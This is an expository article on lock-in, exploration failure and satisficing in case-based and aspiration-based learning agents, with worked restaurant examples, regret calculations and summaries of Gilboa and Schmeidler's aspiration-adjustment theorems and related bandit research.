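# Lock-in and exploration failure in case-based and aspiration-based learning agents

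## How an agent chooses from past cases and past payoffs

Lock-in and exploration failure are two ways in which an agent that learns from its own experience can persist in a mistake. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, faces much the same choice many times and tends to choose whatever has worked so far. It can therefore neglect a good option that it never tried, or that happened to turn out badly the one time it did, and so miss the only evidence that could correct the mistake. Economists and psychologists have studied such agents since the 1950s as models of human choice, and computer scientists study them as algorithms. The problem also arises when developers retrain a predictor or a language model on the outcomes of its own earlier decisions.

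### A repeated choice with most of the results hidden

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) uses the example of a diner who repeatedly chooses a restaurant. Each restaurant is an act, meaning an option the diner can choose, and the payoff is a number that represents how much the diner enjoys the meal. Payoffs vary from visit to visit because cooks have good and bad nights. In the standard set-up, each visit's payoff is an independent draw from a fixed distribution for that restaurant, and the diner knows none of these distributions. The best act is the one with the highest mean payoff, and every act with a lower mean is suboptimal.

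Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", because the agent is like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The problem is hard because the agent does not see the payoffs of the acts it did not choose. The diner who goes to the noodle bar learns nothing about the pizzeria, whereas an investor who buys one share can still see the prices of all the others.

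Every choice therefore yields both a meal and information, but the place likely to serve the best meal can differ from the place the agent would learn most from trying. Going where the food has been best so far is called exploitation, and going somewhere doubtful to find out how good it is is called exploration. *Bandit Social Learning under Myopic Behavior* describes the same conflict among customers who read one another's reviews. The group would benefit if somebody tried the unfamiliar product, but each customer tends to buy whatever looks best at the moment.

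### Cases, similarity and two ways of scoring an act

In expected utility theory, the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, an agent lists every possible state of the world, gives each a probability, and takes the act with the highest probability-weighted payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, doubt that people can do this outside fairly simple problems. For example, a couple hiring a nanny could hardly list every way each candidate might turn out, let alone attach probabilities. Instead, they ask for references to learn how each candidate did in similar jobs. The idea of judging by similar cases goes back to David Hume, who held that we expect similar effects from causes that look similar.

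In this theory, a case is a triple (q, a, r) made up of a past problem q, the act a that somebody chose in it, and the result r. The agent's memory is the set of cases it knows about, including those it has heard of from others. The similarity function s(p, q) gives the weight, between 0 and 1, of past problem q in judging the present problem p. This weight reflects recall as well as resemblance, so a case that never comes to mind has weight zero. The payoff of result r is u(r). A result counts in favor of an act if its payoff is above the aspiration level H, and against the act if its payoff is below H.

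The agent then gives each act a cumulative score,

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) [u(r) − H],

where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent, or whoever the case is about, chose a. The agent takes the act with the highest U. The average score V(a) is U(a) divided by the total similarity weight Σ s(p, q) of the same cases, so that the number of trials drops out.

Suppose the diner remembers three meals, on a scale from 0 to 10. The noodle bar gave a 6 on a crowded Friday (similarity to tonight 0.5) and a 7 yesterday (similarity 1). The pizzeria gave a 9 on another Friday (similarity 0.5). A new bistro has opened, and the diner has never been there. With H at 5, the noodle bar's cumulative score is 0.5 × (6 − 5) + 1 × (7 − 5) = 2.5 and the pizzeria's is 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 2. Dividing by the weights, 1.5 and 0.5, gives average scores of about 1.67 and 4. Here are the scores at three aspiration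 levels:

| H | U: noodle bar | U: pizzeria | U: bistro | V: noodle bar | V: pizzeria | V: bistro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **2.5** | 2 | 0 | 1.67 | **4** | 0 |
| 6.5 | 0.25 | **1.25** | 0 | 0.17 | **2.5** | 0 |
| 10 | −5 | −0.5 | **0** | −3.33 | −1 | **0** |

At H = 5, a diner who chooses by U returns to the noodle bar, although both meals there were worse than the one at the pizzeria, because the noodle bar has the longer and more relevant record. Raising H to 6.5 reverses the ranking of the two restaurants. A rise of c in the aspiration level lowers U(a) by c times the total similarity weight of a's cases, so the acts with the most history lose the most. Under V, the same rise lowers V by exactly c for every tried act, so it can change how those acts rank against the bistro but not against each other. The zero point of the payoff scale therefore matters a good deal here, although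 it is arbitrary in expected utility theory.

Neither score is obviously the right one, and Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that they suit different questions. A diner whose guest asks for the best restaurant in town should recommend the one with the highest V. The same diner may go elsewhere tonight after eating there yesterday, and U can capture that because each further visit lowers the score when H is high. On this reading, U describes changing tastes as much as learning. A defect of V is that a single past case gives the same score whether its similarity is 0.01 or 1, but the score jumps to zero when similarity reaches zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler treat U as the primary formula, partly because of a theorem about moving aspiration levels, but they concede that it looks inappropriate for a repeated problem in which H stays fixed.

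The formula also has an axiomatic basis. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, state conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent ranks acts as if by a similarity-weighted sum of past payoffs. Their working paper of the same title, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), stresses that an observer can derive both the payoffs and the similarity weights from preferences, much as expected utility theory derives utilities and probabilities. The theory does not assume probabilities or states of the world, and the agent evaluates any two acts on entirely separate sets of cases. The axioms make the theory precise and refutable, but they do not guarantee that an agent who satisfies them will do well.

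### Why search stops at the aspiration level

The bistro scores zero in every row of the table because no remembered case involves it, and a sum over no cases is zero. (V would require dividing by zero, so it is set to zero by convention.) The formula measures payoffs relative to H, so a tried act would also score zero if its payoff had always been exactly H. In effect, the agent treats every untried act as one that will just meet its aspirations.

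The diner therefore stops searching once a meal exceeds H. Suppose each restaurant always serves the same quality of meal, and the diner starts with an empty memory and chooses by U. All scores are zero, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the meal falls short of H, that restaurant's score turns negative while the others remain at zero, so the diner goes somewhere new the next evening. This continues until a meal exceeds H. That restaurant then has a positive score, which no untried restaurant can match, and each further visit adds to its lead. The diner goes there forever, even if better restaurants remain untried. The diner runs out of new places only if every restaurant falls short, and then has to choose among those already tried.

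The diner tries new places only because the old ones disappoint, not as deliberate exploration, and how many places the diner ever tries depends on how high H is.

The idea of an agent that stops at "good enough" is older than case-based decision theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people carry out the calculations of classical rational choice in situations of any complexity. He proposed a simpler rule, in which a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price takes the first offer above it. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon explained that the seller often can't compare the two, because offers arrive one at a time and each must be accepted or refused before the next is seen. Working out the best possible cut-off would require nearly complete knowledge of future offers. Keeping an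 option that meets the aspiration level, without looking for a better one, is now called satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

A laboratory experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, reported in *Search and Satisficing*, supports the stopping rule. Most subjects looked through the options one after another and stopped when they reached a satisfactory level, which shifted systematically with the environment. The experiment tested how people search before making a choice, so it bears less directly on the diner, who has to eat the meal to learn its payoff and faces the choice again the next day. A diner who stops too early also loses every evening, rather than once as a seller does.

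### Agents that keep probabilities instead of cases

Agents in a second family store a probability for each act instead of a record of cases. They choose at random according to these probabilities and raise an act's probability after it yields a good payoff. In the classic model of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, as Gilboa and Schmeidler describe it, the agent raises the probability of its latest act only if the payoff exceeds an aspiration level. Other models in the family have no aspiration level, and any positive payoff makes the act that produced it more likely.

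Both kinds of agent repeat what has gone well, but an agent that chooses by U keeps its cases, so it can rescore all of them when its aspiration level changes. A meal that once seemed fine can then count against the restaurant that served it. This agent chooses deterministically, apart from ties. An agent that has kept only probabilities can't rescore past cases, but it chooses randomly, so it may try an act again as long as the act's probability stays above zero. Whether it does so often enough depends on how fast the probabilities shrink.

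### Lock-in and the failures that resemble it

A greedy agent always takes the act with the highest current estimate. The estimate is often the plain average of the act's past payoffs, which equals V when all cases are equally similar and H is left out. Suppose the pizzeria is worth 8 on average and the noodle bar 6, but the diner's one visit to the pizzeria fell on a bad night and gave a 3. The pizzeria's average can change only through another visit, so if the noodle bar's average stays above 3, a greedy diner never goes back to the pizzeria.

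That diner suffers from exploration failure, which means trying a better act too few times ever to learn that it is better. The diner is also in lock-in, which means choosing a suboptimal act in every period from some time on, or in a share of periods that tends to one as the number of periods grows. The limit of that share is called the act's limit frequency. An agent can try other acts infinitely often and still be in lock-in, as long as the share of periods it spends on them tends to zero.

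Lock-in and exploration failure usually occur together. An agent that rotates between two mediocre restaurants and never enters the good one has failed to explore without settling on a single act. Lock-in without exploration failure is odder, but it occurs in an example from Gilboa and Schmeidler. An agent remembers ten cases in which act a paid 1 and two in which act b paid 4, all equally similar to the present problem. With H at 0, the cumulative scores are 10 and 8, so the agent chooses a. If a keeps paying 1, its lead grows and the agent never returns to b. The agent already has evidence that b is better, but its scoring rule sums payoffs across cases, so a's more numerous successes outweigh b's larger ones. At H = 2 the scores become −10 and 4, and the agent picks b.

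Some agents fail without ever settling on one option. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe Mary, who chooses between pizza and Chinese food for lunch. Both fall short of her aspiration level, so each pizza lowers pizza's score by 1 and each Chinese meal lowers Chinese food's score by 2. She always chooses the option with the higher score, which keeps the two scores close together, so in the limit she eats pizza two-thirds of the time and Chinese food one-third. More exploration would not help her, because she already tries both options infinitely often. She may not be making a mistake, since she may simply like variety. But if the scores are supposed to track which lunch is better, she keeps choosing the worse one a third of the time.

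An agent may also keep switching acts without the frequencies of its choices converging. If every act yields exactly H, all scores stay at zero and any sequence of choices is consistent with the rule, including sequences in which the frequencies have no limit. If there are infinitely many acts and none can reach the aspiration level, every tried act has a negative score and there is always an untried act with a score of zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that the agent then goes on trying new acts indefinitely. It may try the best act early and never return to it.

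Regret puts a common price on all of these. After T periods it is

R(T) = T μ* − Σ μ(aₜ),

where μ* is the mean payoff of the best act and μ(aₜ) the mean payoff of the act chosen in period t. A diner who eats at the noodle bar (mean 6) when the pizzeria (mean 8) is open loses 2 an evening, or 730 over a year. Mary loses 1 with every Chinese meal, about a third of a point per lunch. In both examples regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of periods, so a regret curve alone cannot tell an agent that lacks evidence from one that has the evidence and misuses it. With a finite set of acts, regret grows more slowly than T exactly when the share of periods spent on suboptimal acts tends to zero.

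## A fixed aspiration level: settling too early or never settling

Suppose that the diner's aspiration level H never moves, that every evening poses the same problem, and that a meal at one restaurant has no bearing on the score of any other. The cumulative score of an act then reduces to

U(a) = n(a) × [m(a) − H],

where n(a) is the number of times the agent has chosen a, and m(a) is the average payoff from those trials. Choosing an act with mean payoff μ changes its score by μ − H on average and leaves all the other scores where they were. The long-run behavior therefore depends on which acts have means above H. The same formula appears in computer science as "risk-sensitive satisficing", which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyze as a bandit algorithm.

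### How luck picks the winner when H is low

Suppose three acts always pay 1, 2 and 3, and the aspiration level H is 0. Every act pays more than H, so the agent keeps whichever one it tries first. If that act pays 1, the agent has locked in on a strictly dominated act, meaning that another act always pays more. An investor with modest aspirations could likewise keep a portfolio even if another available portfolio always earned more.

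When payoffs are random, an unlucky start can make the agent abandon its first act, but early luck still decides which act it settles on. Suppose that one act pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.9, that both otherwise pay 0, and that H is 0.5. Each trial then moves the chosen act's score up or down by half a point. If a score rises with probability p, and p is more than one half, the chance that it ever drops below its starting point is (1 − p)/p. For the worse act this is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, so an agent that begins with the worse act has a one-in-three chance of never trying the better one. If the agent tosses a coin for its first act and stays put when scores tie, the chance that it settles permanently on the worse act is one in five.

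More generally, if H is below the mean of at least one act and does not equal any act's mean, the agent settles with probability one on an act whose mean is above H. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove the main step by contradiction. Suppose the agent tried every satisfactory act only finitely often. The scores of those acts would then stop changing, while the agent kept choosing some unsatisfactory act whose score fell without limit. Eventually that score would fall below the others, and the agent would have to switch to another act. So the agent must try at least one satisfactory act infinitely often. That act's score rises without limit, and the agent stops choosing the unsatisfactory acts.

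If several acts are satisfactory, the agent ends up with only one of them. Each time it switches to one, there is a positive chance that the act's score never again falls below another act's, so the switching eventually stops. The best act's only advantage is its smaller risk of a bad run, and it has that advantage only if the agent tries it.

### An H that singles out the best act

With H = 2.5, the acts that pay 1, 2 and 3 score −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 after one trial. The agent tries the third act after at most two payoffs below H and then keeps choosing it.

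The harder case is a good act with a bad start. In the previous section, the diner got a 3 on the first visit to the pizzeria, whose mean is 8, and a greedy comparison of averages kept the diner from going back. If the diner instead uses the cumulative score with H = 7, the pizzeria's score is −4 after that visit. The noodle bar, with a mean of 6, loses a point per visit on average, so after about five visits its score falls below the pizzeria's and the diner returns to the pizzeria. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi explain that each new trial changes an average less and less as trials accumulate, so a greedy agent's estimate of a mediocre act stabilizes, whereas the cumulative score keeps falling at a constant average rate for as long as the agent stays with an act whose mean is below H.

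When H lies strictly between the best and second-best means, the agent's expected regret stays below a fixed number no matter how many trials it runs. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derive such a bound for acts that yield 1 or 0, with H midway between the two highest means. For two acts that yield 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the bound is about 50. For 0.501 and 0.499 it is about 500, and in their simulations of that harder problem the agent almost always chose the better act after a million trials.

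Their proof is approximate, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because it treats the number of trials of each act as fixed even though the agent's choices depend on earlier payoffs. A more direct argument avoids this problem. The best act's score drifts upward, so it has a lowest value over the whole future, −W, and W has a finite expectation. The agent chooses a worse act only when that act's score is at least −W. Since the worse act's score drifts downward, the expected number of such trials is finite, and so is the expected regret.

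This is better than an agent without prior knowledge can do. In the standard bandit problem, the regret of any generally reliable algorithm must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. An agent with H between the two best means can avoid this bound because it already knows that exactly one act has a mean payoff above H.

### Permanent dissatisfaction

If H is above every act's mean payoff, an act's score falls on average each time the agent chooses it. As with Mary's lunches, the scores stay roughly level, so n(a) × (H − μ(a)) is about the same for every act. The limit frequency of each act is therefore proportional to 1/(H − μ(a)). Itzhak Gilboa and Amit Pazgal proved a general version of this result in 2001, which holds with probability one for random payoffs, even if single payoffs sometimes exceed H.

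With an aspiration level of H = 4, each trial lowers the scores of the acts paying 1, 2 and 3 by 3, 2 and 1 points, respectively. After eleven periods, the agent has chosen these acts two, three and six times, all three scores are −6, and the pattern repeats. The limit frequencies are therefore 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11, and the average payoff is 26/11, or about 2.36. The table shows the same three acts at other aspiration levels.

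| H | Long-run shares of the acts paying 1, 2 and 3 | Average payoff | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all on the first act tried | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 1 or 0 |
| 1.5 | all on the act paying 2 or the act paying 3, whichever comes first | 2 or 3 | 1 or 0 |
| 2.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.88 | 2.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 | 2.06 | 0.94 |

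Raising H beyond the best mean makes the agent less selective. At H = 13 the three acts fall short by 12, 11 and 10, so the agent treats them almost alike. As H grows further, the average payoff approaches 2, the payoff from choosing at random. An investor with such a high aspiration level would keep trading among all portfolios, including the bad ones.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated this rule on eight acts that pay 1 or 0, with success probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Regret stayed low when H was the midpoint between the two best means, but it grew linearly when H was 1, the upper limit for any mean. By the frequency formula, if the eight means were evenly spaced from 1/9 to 8/9, an agent with H = 1 would choose the best act in only 37% of trials and earn about 0.22 less per trial, on average, than if it always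 chose that act.

They also rewrite the rule in a form that makes the switching easier to understand. Dividing every score by the total number of trials N and adding H does not change the ranking, and it turns the score into an estimate,

q(a) = (1 − n(a)/N) × H + (n(a)/N) × m(a),

a weighted average of H and the act's observed average. The less of its time the agent spends on an act, the closer the estimate is to H. In one of their simulations, an act with a success probability of 0.2 had a low estimate while the program forced the agent to try it. Once the agent could abandon it, the estimate drifted back up to H, which was 0.6, although the agent had not discarded any data.

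A dissatisfied agent therefore comes to rate neglected acts above anything it is currently choosing, and it goes back to them. A satisfied agent's current act has an estimate above H, and the estimates of neglected acts never catch up with it. The drift therefore does not protect an agent that has settled too early.

### Seeing the payoffs of every act

An agent with a low aspiration level H may lack evidence about the better acts, while one with a high H tries every act infinitely often and so has ample evidence about all of them. To see how much of the problem comes from missing evidence, we can suppose that the agent learns the payoff of every act in every period, including those it did not choose, and counts them all as cases.

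After t periods each act then has t cases, and its score is t × [m(a) − H]. The aspiration level subtracts the same amount, tH, from every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The agent therefore ranks acts by their average payoffs, which converge to the means, and the limit frequency of the best act is one with probability one. This holds for any H, even one that changes over time. The cumulative rule goes wrong in the ordinary bandit problem because the agent's own choices give acts different numbers of cases.

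Full information for a limited time helps only some agents. With H = 0, one period of full information gives the acts that pay 1, 2 and 3 scores equal to their payoffs, so the agent chooses the third act and keeps choosing it. If payoffs are random and H is below the mean payoff of at least one act, a long enough initial phase of full information brings the probability of settling on the best act as close to one as desired.

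If H is above every mean, no finite amount of information makes a lasting difference. Suppose an agent with H = 4 sees all three payoffs for 100 periods, which leaves the scores at −300, −200 and −100. It then chooses the best act for 100 periods, until that act's score reaches −200. For the next 150 periods it divides its time between the two better acts, until all three scores are at −300. After that, it returns to choosing the three acts, from worst to best, in shares of 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. The agent could work out from its memory which act is best, but its rule doesn't include that step.

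### Regret measured against the aspiration level

It may seem unfair to blame an agent for missing the best act when it only wanted a good enough one. Several recent papers therefore measure satisficing regret, the sum over periods of

max{H − μ(aₜ), 0}.

Satisficing regret increases each time an agent chooses an act whose mean is below H, and a surplus in one period cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Lock-in on a satisfactory act is therefore a success by this measure. With H = 1.5, an agent that always keeps the act that yields 2 adds no satisficing regret after it settles, although its standard regret grows by 1 per period.

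If at least one mean exceeds H, the cumulative rule makes a finite expected number of unsatisfactory choices, because the argument about the lowest point of an upward-drifting score works for any satisfactory act. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, give a different algorithm with the same property. It chooses among the acts whose observed averages exceed H and explores when there are none. An earlier paper, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), relaxes the goal differently, letting the agent stop once it is sufficiently confident that an act is satisfactory. Regret for that goal can also stay bounded, but it grows logarithmically if the agent must be certain.

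These algorithms matter most when H turns out to be unattainable. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) proposes SELECT, a procedure that works in rounds. Each round starts by running an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picking a candidate at random from the choices that algorithm made. SELECT then tries the candidate a set number of times and keeps it as long as a cautious estimate of its mean stays at or above H. If the estimate falls below H, a new, longer round begins.

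When some act has a mean above H, the expected satisficing regret of SELECT does not grow with the number of periods. With K acts it is at most of the order of K divided by the distance between H and the best mean, up to logarithmic factors, and Feng and colleagues show that no algorithm can do substantially better on every such problem. When no act reaches H, the standard regret of SELECT grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods, so the loss per period tends to zero, whereas under the cumulative rule it stays constant. Endless switching is therefore a defect of the cumulative rule, and an agent whose target is too high can avoid it by using a different rule.

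Although SELECT's expected satisficing regret is bounded, Feng and colleagues prove that it has a small but not negligible chance of spending a fixed fraction of all periods on an unsatisfactory act. Their second version makes such runs much rarer while keeping the expected regret bounded. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends the bounded-regret result to agents with limited budgets, such as a shop with a fixed stock to sell, provided that some mixture of acts meets the target within the budget.

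All of these guarantees assume that the mean payoffs never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, show that a single change at an unknown time rules out bounded satisficing regret in general, even if some act is satisfactory both before and after the change. The slowest achievable growth in regret is then logarithmic in the number of periods. Bounded regret is still possible in the special case where one act is satisfactory throughout and no satisfactory act ever becomes unsatisfactory.

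After a change, the cumulative rule can do far worse than logarithmic growth, because an agent stays longer with an act that has gone bad if the act had served it well for longer. Suppose a restaurant has beaten H by an average of one point over 300 visits, so its score is about 300. If the cook then leaves and the mean drops to one point below H, the diner needs about 300 more visits before the score falls to zero and an untried restaurant looks as good.

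### Where H has to be

Sometimes H comes from outside the choice problem. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive, so H would be 0.5 or higher. Feng and colleagues mention a cloud service that has promised to complete 99% of requests on time. In such cases it makes sense to judge the agent by satisficing regret, and a better act that it never finds may not matter much.

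To lead the agent to the best act, H has to fall between the two highest means, and that interval can be very narrow. With success probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, it is 0.002 wide. If 100 acts have means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected distance between the top two is 1/101, so an H drawn the same way has about a 1% chance of landing between them.

If H is slightly above the best mean, the agent takes a small but certain loss in every period, as the row for 3.1 in the table shows. If H is slightly below the second-best mean, the agent may lose nothing, or it may lock in permanently on the second-best act. It cannot distinguish these last two outcomes because it is satisfied in both.

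Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that giving the agent such an H is a type of "cheating", since the two highest means are usually unknown. They also show that the regret bound still holds if H starts outside the right interval but settles in it after finitely many periods. But the agent must estimate the highest means from the payoffs of acts it has chosen to move H there, and a badly placed H can keep it from choosing the best act.

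## Adjusting the aspiration level

In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler adjust the aspiration level H in response to the agent's own payoffs. They prove that with a suitable adjustment rule, the agent ends up choosing the best act almost all the time. The proof covers any standard bandit problem with finitely many acts whose payoffs have finite means and variances. The rule must be "realistic", keeping H close to what the agent has achieved, and "ambitious", keeping the agent from settling for too little.

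### Realism without ambition

A realistic agent moves H toward the best average it has seen. Let B(t) be the highest average payoff among the acts it tried before period t. From the second period on,

H(t) = α H(t − 1) + (1 − α) B(t),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α means slower adjustment. The agent still chooses the act with the highest cumulative score U, but it now measures every past payoff from the current H.

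The rule picks the act by cumulative score and sets the aspiration level, H, from average scores. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that this looks inconsistent, but neither score seems to work for both purposes. H might not converge if it were set from cumulative scores, and an agent that picked acts by average score might never retry one that began badly.

Suppose two acts always pay 1 and 2, H starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the agent tries the poorer act first. H then rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. The poorer act's score over the next four periods is 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.25. It always stays above zero, so the agent never tries the other act, whose score is zero. Realism moves H toward the mean payoff of the best act the agent knows, which here is the poorer act because the agent has tried no other.

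Random payoffs make a realistic agent more restless. Suppose it has stayed with one act for a long time. Each new payoff shifts that act's average a little, and H follows with a lag. Multiplying the difference between the two by the number of trials gives a score of approximately

U ≈ α e₁ + α² e₂ + α³ e₃ + …,

where e₁ is the latest payoff minus the act's average, e₂ is the same difference for the payoff before it, and so on. The length of the record has dropped out, and only the last few payoffs matter. In the previous section, a diner with a fixed H needed about 300 disappointing visits to give up on a restaurant after 300 good ones. With a realistic H, one below-average meal can be enough to send the diner to an untried restaurant the next evening.

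An act with a bad record has a harder time getting another chance. If the agent abandoned an act after n trials, and the act's average payoff is g below the current favorite's, the act scores about −n × g. The agent returns to it only if bad recent payoffs push the favorite's score below that. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1, α is 0.5, the favorite succeeds 60% of the time, and a better act failed in both of its trials. The better act scores about −1.2. The favorite's score can't fall much below −0.6 while its average stays near 0.6, so the agent has locked in on the worse act.

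If payoffs have no lower bound, a bad enough run will eventually occur, but it can take an extremely long time. When payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an act trails by 1 after ten trials, the run required is a 17-standard-deviation event.

### A high start

An agent can be ambitious by starting with a high H. With the acts that pay 1 and 2, any starting H above 1 is high enough. If H starts at 10 and the agent tries the poorer act first, H falls to 5.5 and that act's score is −4.5. The agent therefore tries the better act next, and stays with it as H falls toward 2.

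When payoffs are random, one trial per act is not enough, and H must stay high until each act's average payoff is close to its mean. By Theorem 1, for any given payoff distributions, any α and any error probability ε > 0, there is a level H₀ such that if the agent starts at H₀ or higher, the limit frequency of the best acts is one with probability at least 1 − ε.

The proof starts with a number K of trials per act after which, with high probability, every act's average payoff stays within a third of the gap between the best mean and the next one down. The act with the highest average is then a best act. While the aspiration level H is far above all payoffs, every act falls short of it by nearly the same amount, and no act receives more than twice as many trials as another. With k acts, each act therefore gets at least K trials within 2kK periods. After that, H settles at the best mean. The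 best act's shortfall shrinks toward zero while the others' shortfalls do not, so the share of periods in which the agent chooses the others goes to zero.

The agent can't compute H₀ because it depends on the unknown distributions, so any starting level it picks may be too low. The starting level used in the proof can also be very large. Take two acts with payoffs between 0 and 1, and suppose ten trials of each are enough, which makes the trial phase 40 periods long. The proof then requires a starting level of about 2 × (1/α)⁴⁰, which is roughly 2 trillion for α = 0.5, 135 for α = 0.9 and 3 for α = 0.99. Lower levels may well work, since this is only a sufficient condition, but these figures show why Gilboa and Schmeidler require that H not adjust too fast. In Henrich Greve's simulation of organizations, slow adjustment also led to higher performance when managers learned their aspiration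 levels under uncertainty.

### Occasional pushes

The other way to be ambitious is to raise H from time to time. In certain periods the agent ignores the averaging formula and sets H to B(t) + h, where h is a positive constant. There must be infinitely many such periods, but their share of all periods must tend to zero. For example, they could be periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

By Theorem 2, the limit frequency of the best acts is then one with probability one, for any payoff distributions and any starting value of H. Gilboa and Schmeidler write that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". This guarantee is much stronger than Theorem 1's, because one rule works for every problem, with no remaining probability of error.

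Suppose a push of h = 0.5 in period 11 raises H to 1.5 for the agent stuck on the act that yields 1. After ten trials, that act's score drops to 10 × (1 − 1.5) = −5. The untried act still scores zero, so the agent tries it and receives 2. In the next period H is 1.75, the better act scores 0.25 and the poorer one scores −7.5. The agent stays with the better act as H rises toward 2.

Later pushes can bring the poorer act back. Let the favorite have n₁ trials and the best average, and let the abandoned act have n₂ trials and an average that is lower by g. At a push, the favorite scores −h n₁ and the abandoned act scores −(h + g) n₂. The agent returns to the abandoned act if its score is higher, that is, if

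n₂ < n₁ × h/(h + g).

With h = 0.5 and g = 1, the fraction is one third, so an agent that has tried the poorer act ten times returns to it only after trying the better act more than 30 times.

H takes a few periods to fall back after a push. It exceeds the best average by h at first, then by αh, then by α²h, and the same condition applies each period with the current excess in place of h. In the example, the fraction falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/9. If the better act has 100 trials at the time of the push and the poorer act has ten, the agent chooses the poorer act twice and then switches back.

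Such a visit can be decisive for a good act with an unlucky start. Suppose the diner's first visit to the pizzeria gave a 3, the noodle bar has since given a 6 on each of 20 visits, H has settled at 6, and α is 0.5. A push of h = 1 lowers the noodle bar's score to −20 and the pizzeria's to −4, so the diner goes back to the pizzeria. If it now gives an 8 every time, its average rises to 5.5, 6.33 and 6.75 over three visits. By then its average is higher than the noodle bar's, and the diner stays.

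Most of the proof of Theorem 2 follows from this condition. If the agent tried some act only finitely often, n₂ would stop growing while n₁ × h/(h + g) grew without limit, and a later push would make the agent choose that act again. So the agent tries every act infinitely often, all the averages converge to the means, and the best average eventually belongs to a best act. Between pushes, the excess of H shrinks toward zero, which lowers the number of trials a worse act can have and still be chosen. The pushes and the few periods H takes to come down after each one make up a vanishing share of all periods.

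The details of the rule can vary a good deal. H need not change in every period, the adjustment need not be a weighted average with fixed weights, and the timing and size of the pushes may depend on what has happened so far. But some conditions are necessary:

- If the size of a push in period t were only 1/t, the favorite's score would never fall below −1 at a push. An abandoned act with n₂ × g above 1 would then never return.
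- If a push came every tenth period forever, the act paying 1 in the example would keep a sixth of all periods.
- If H stayed at 2.5 after a push instead of coming back down, the poorer act would get a quarter of all periods, by the frequency formula for a fixed H.

Gilboa and Schmeidler compare their rule to simulated annealing, an optimization method that improves a solution step by step but adds random disturbances to avoid getting stuck. Realism leads the agent to the best act among those it has tried often enough, and the pushes to the aspiration level act as the disturbances.

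### Re-scoring old payoffs

An agent could score each payoff once, against the aspiration level H in that period, and store only that score instead of re-scoring its cases whenever H changes. Theorem 1 fails for such an agent because a high initial H can leave a good act with a permanently low score.

Suppose the diner starts with H = 100 and α = 0.5 and gets a 3 on the first visit to the pizzeria. This permanently adds −97 to the pizzeria's total. H drops to 51.5, and the diner tries the noodle bar, which always gives a 6. The first visit there adds −45.5 to the noodle bar's total, the next −22.75, the next −11.375, and so on as H falls. Because this total approaches −91 and never reaches −97, the diner never returns to the pizzeria, although it would give an 8 on every later visit.

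A diner who re-scores past visits returns to the pizzeria on the fourth evening. H is then 17.375, so the pizzeria's single visit counts as −14.375 and the noodle bar's two visits count as −22.75 in total. From the sixth evening on, the diner eats only at the pizzeria. The high early aspiration level led the diner to try both restaurants, and it no longer distorts the comparison between them.

According to Gilboa and Schmeidler, Theorem 2 holds even without re-scoring, because each push lowers the favorite's total and the losses accumulate. But it may take many pushes before the agent switches. In the example, a push of h = 1 takes about 2 points off the noodle bar's total by the time H has come down again, so the diner returns to the pizzeria only after the fourth push. If the pushes come in periods 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the diner waits 10,000 evenings.

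### How long it takes

Neither theorem establishes how fast the agent improves. A limit frequency of one is compatible with regret of order T/log T, which is still about 7% of T after a million periods. Standard bandit algorithms do much better. Upper-confidence-bound methods, for example, add a bonus to the average payoff of rarely tried acts and, when payoffs have known bounds, keep expected regret to order log T.

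The speed of the aspiration rule depends heavily on the schedule of pushes, and Theorem 2 places almost no restriction on that schedule. If the first push came in period one million, an agent stuck on the act with payoff 1 would lose a point in every period before it. Frequent pushes also lose points. If they came in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there would be 1,000 in the first million periods, and nearly every one would send the agent back to the worse act at least once. Pushes at powers of ten would number only six over the same period, but an agent that was still wrong after the push in period 100,000 could stay wrong for the next 900,000 periods. An agent that doesn't know how far apart the means are has much the same difficulty choosing a schedule as choosing how much to explore.

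### Tracking the best or worst payoff

It matters that H follows an average. In *Case-Based Decision Theory and Financial Markets*, Guerdjikova (2004) studied investors who instead set H to the highest or lowest single payoff they have seen. She associates using the highest payoff with people who credit their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck.

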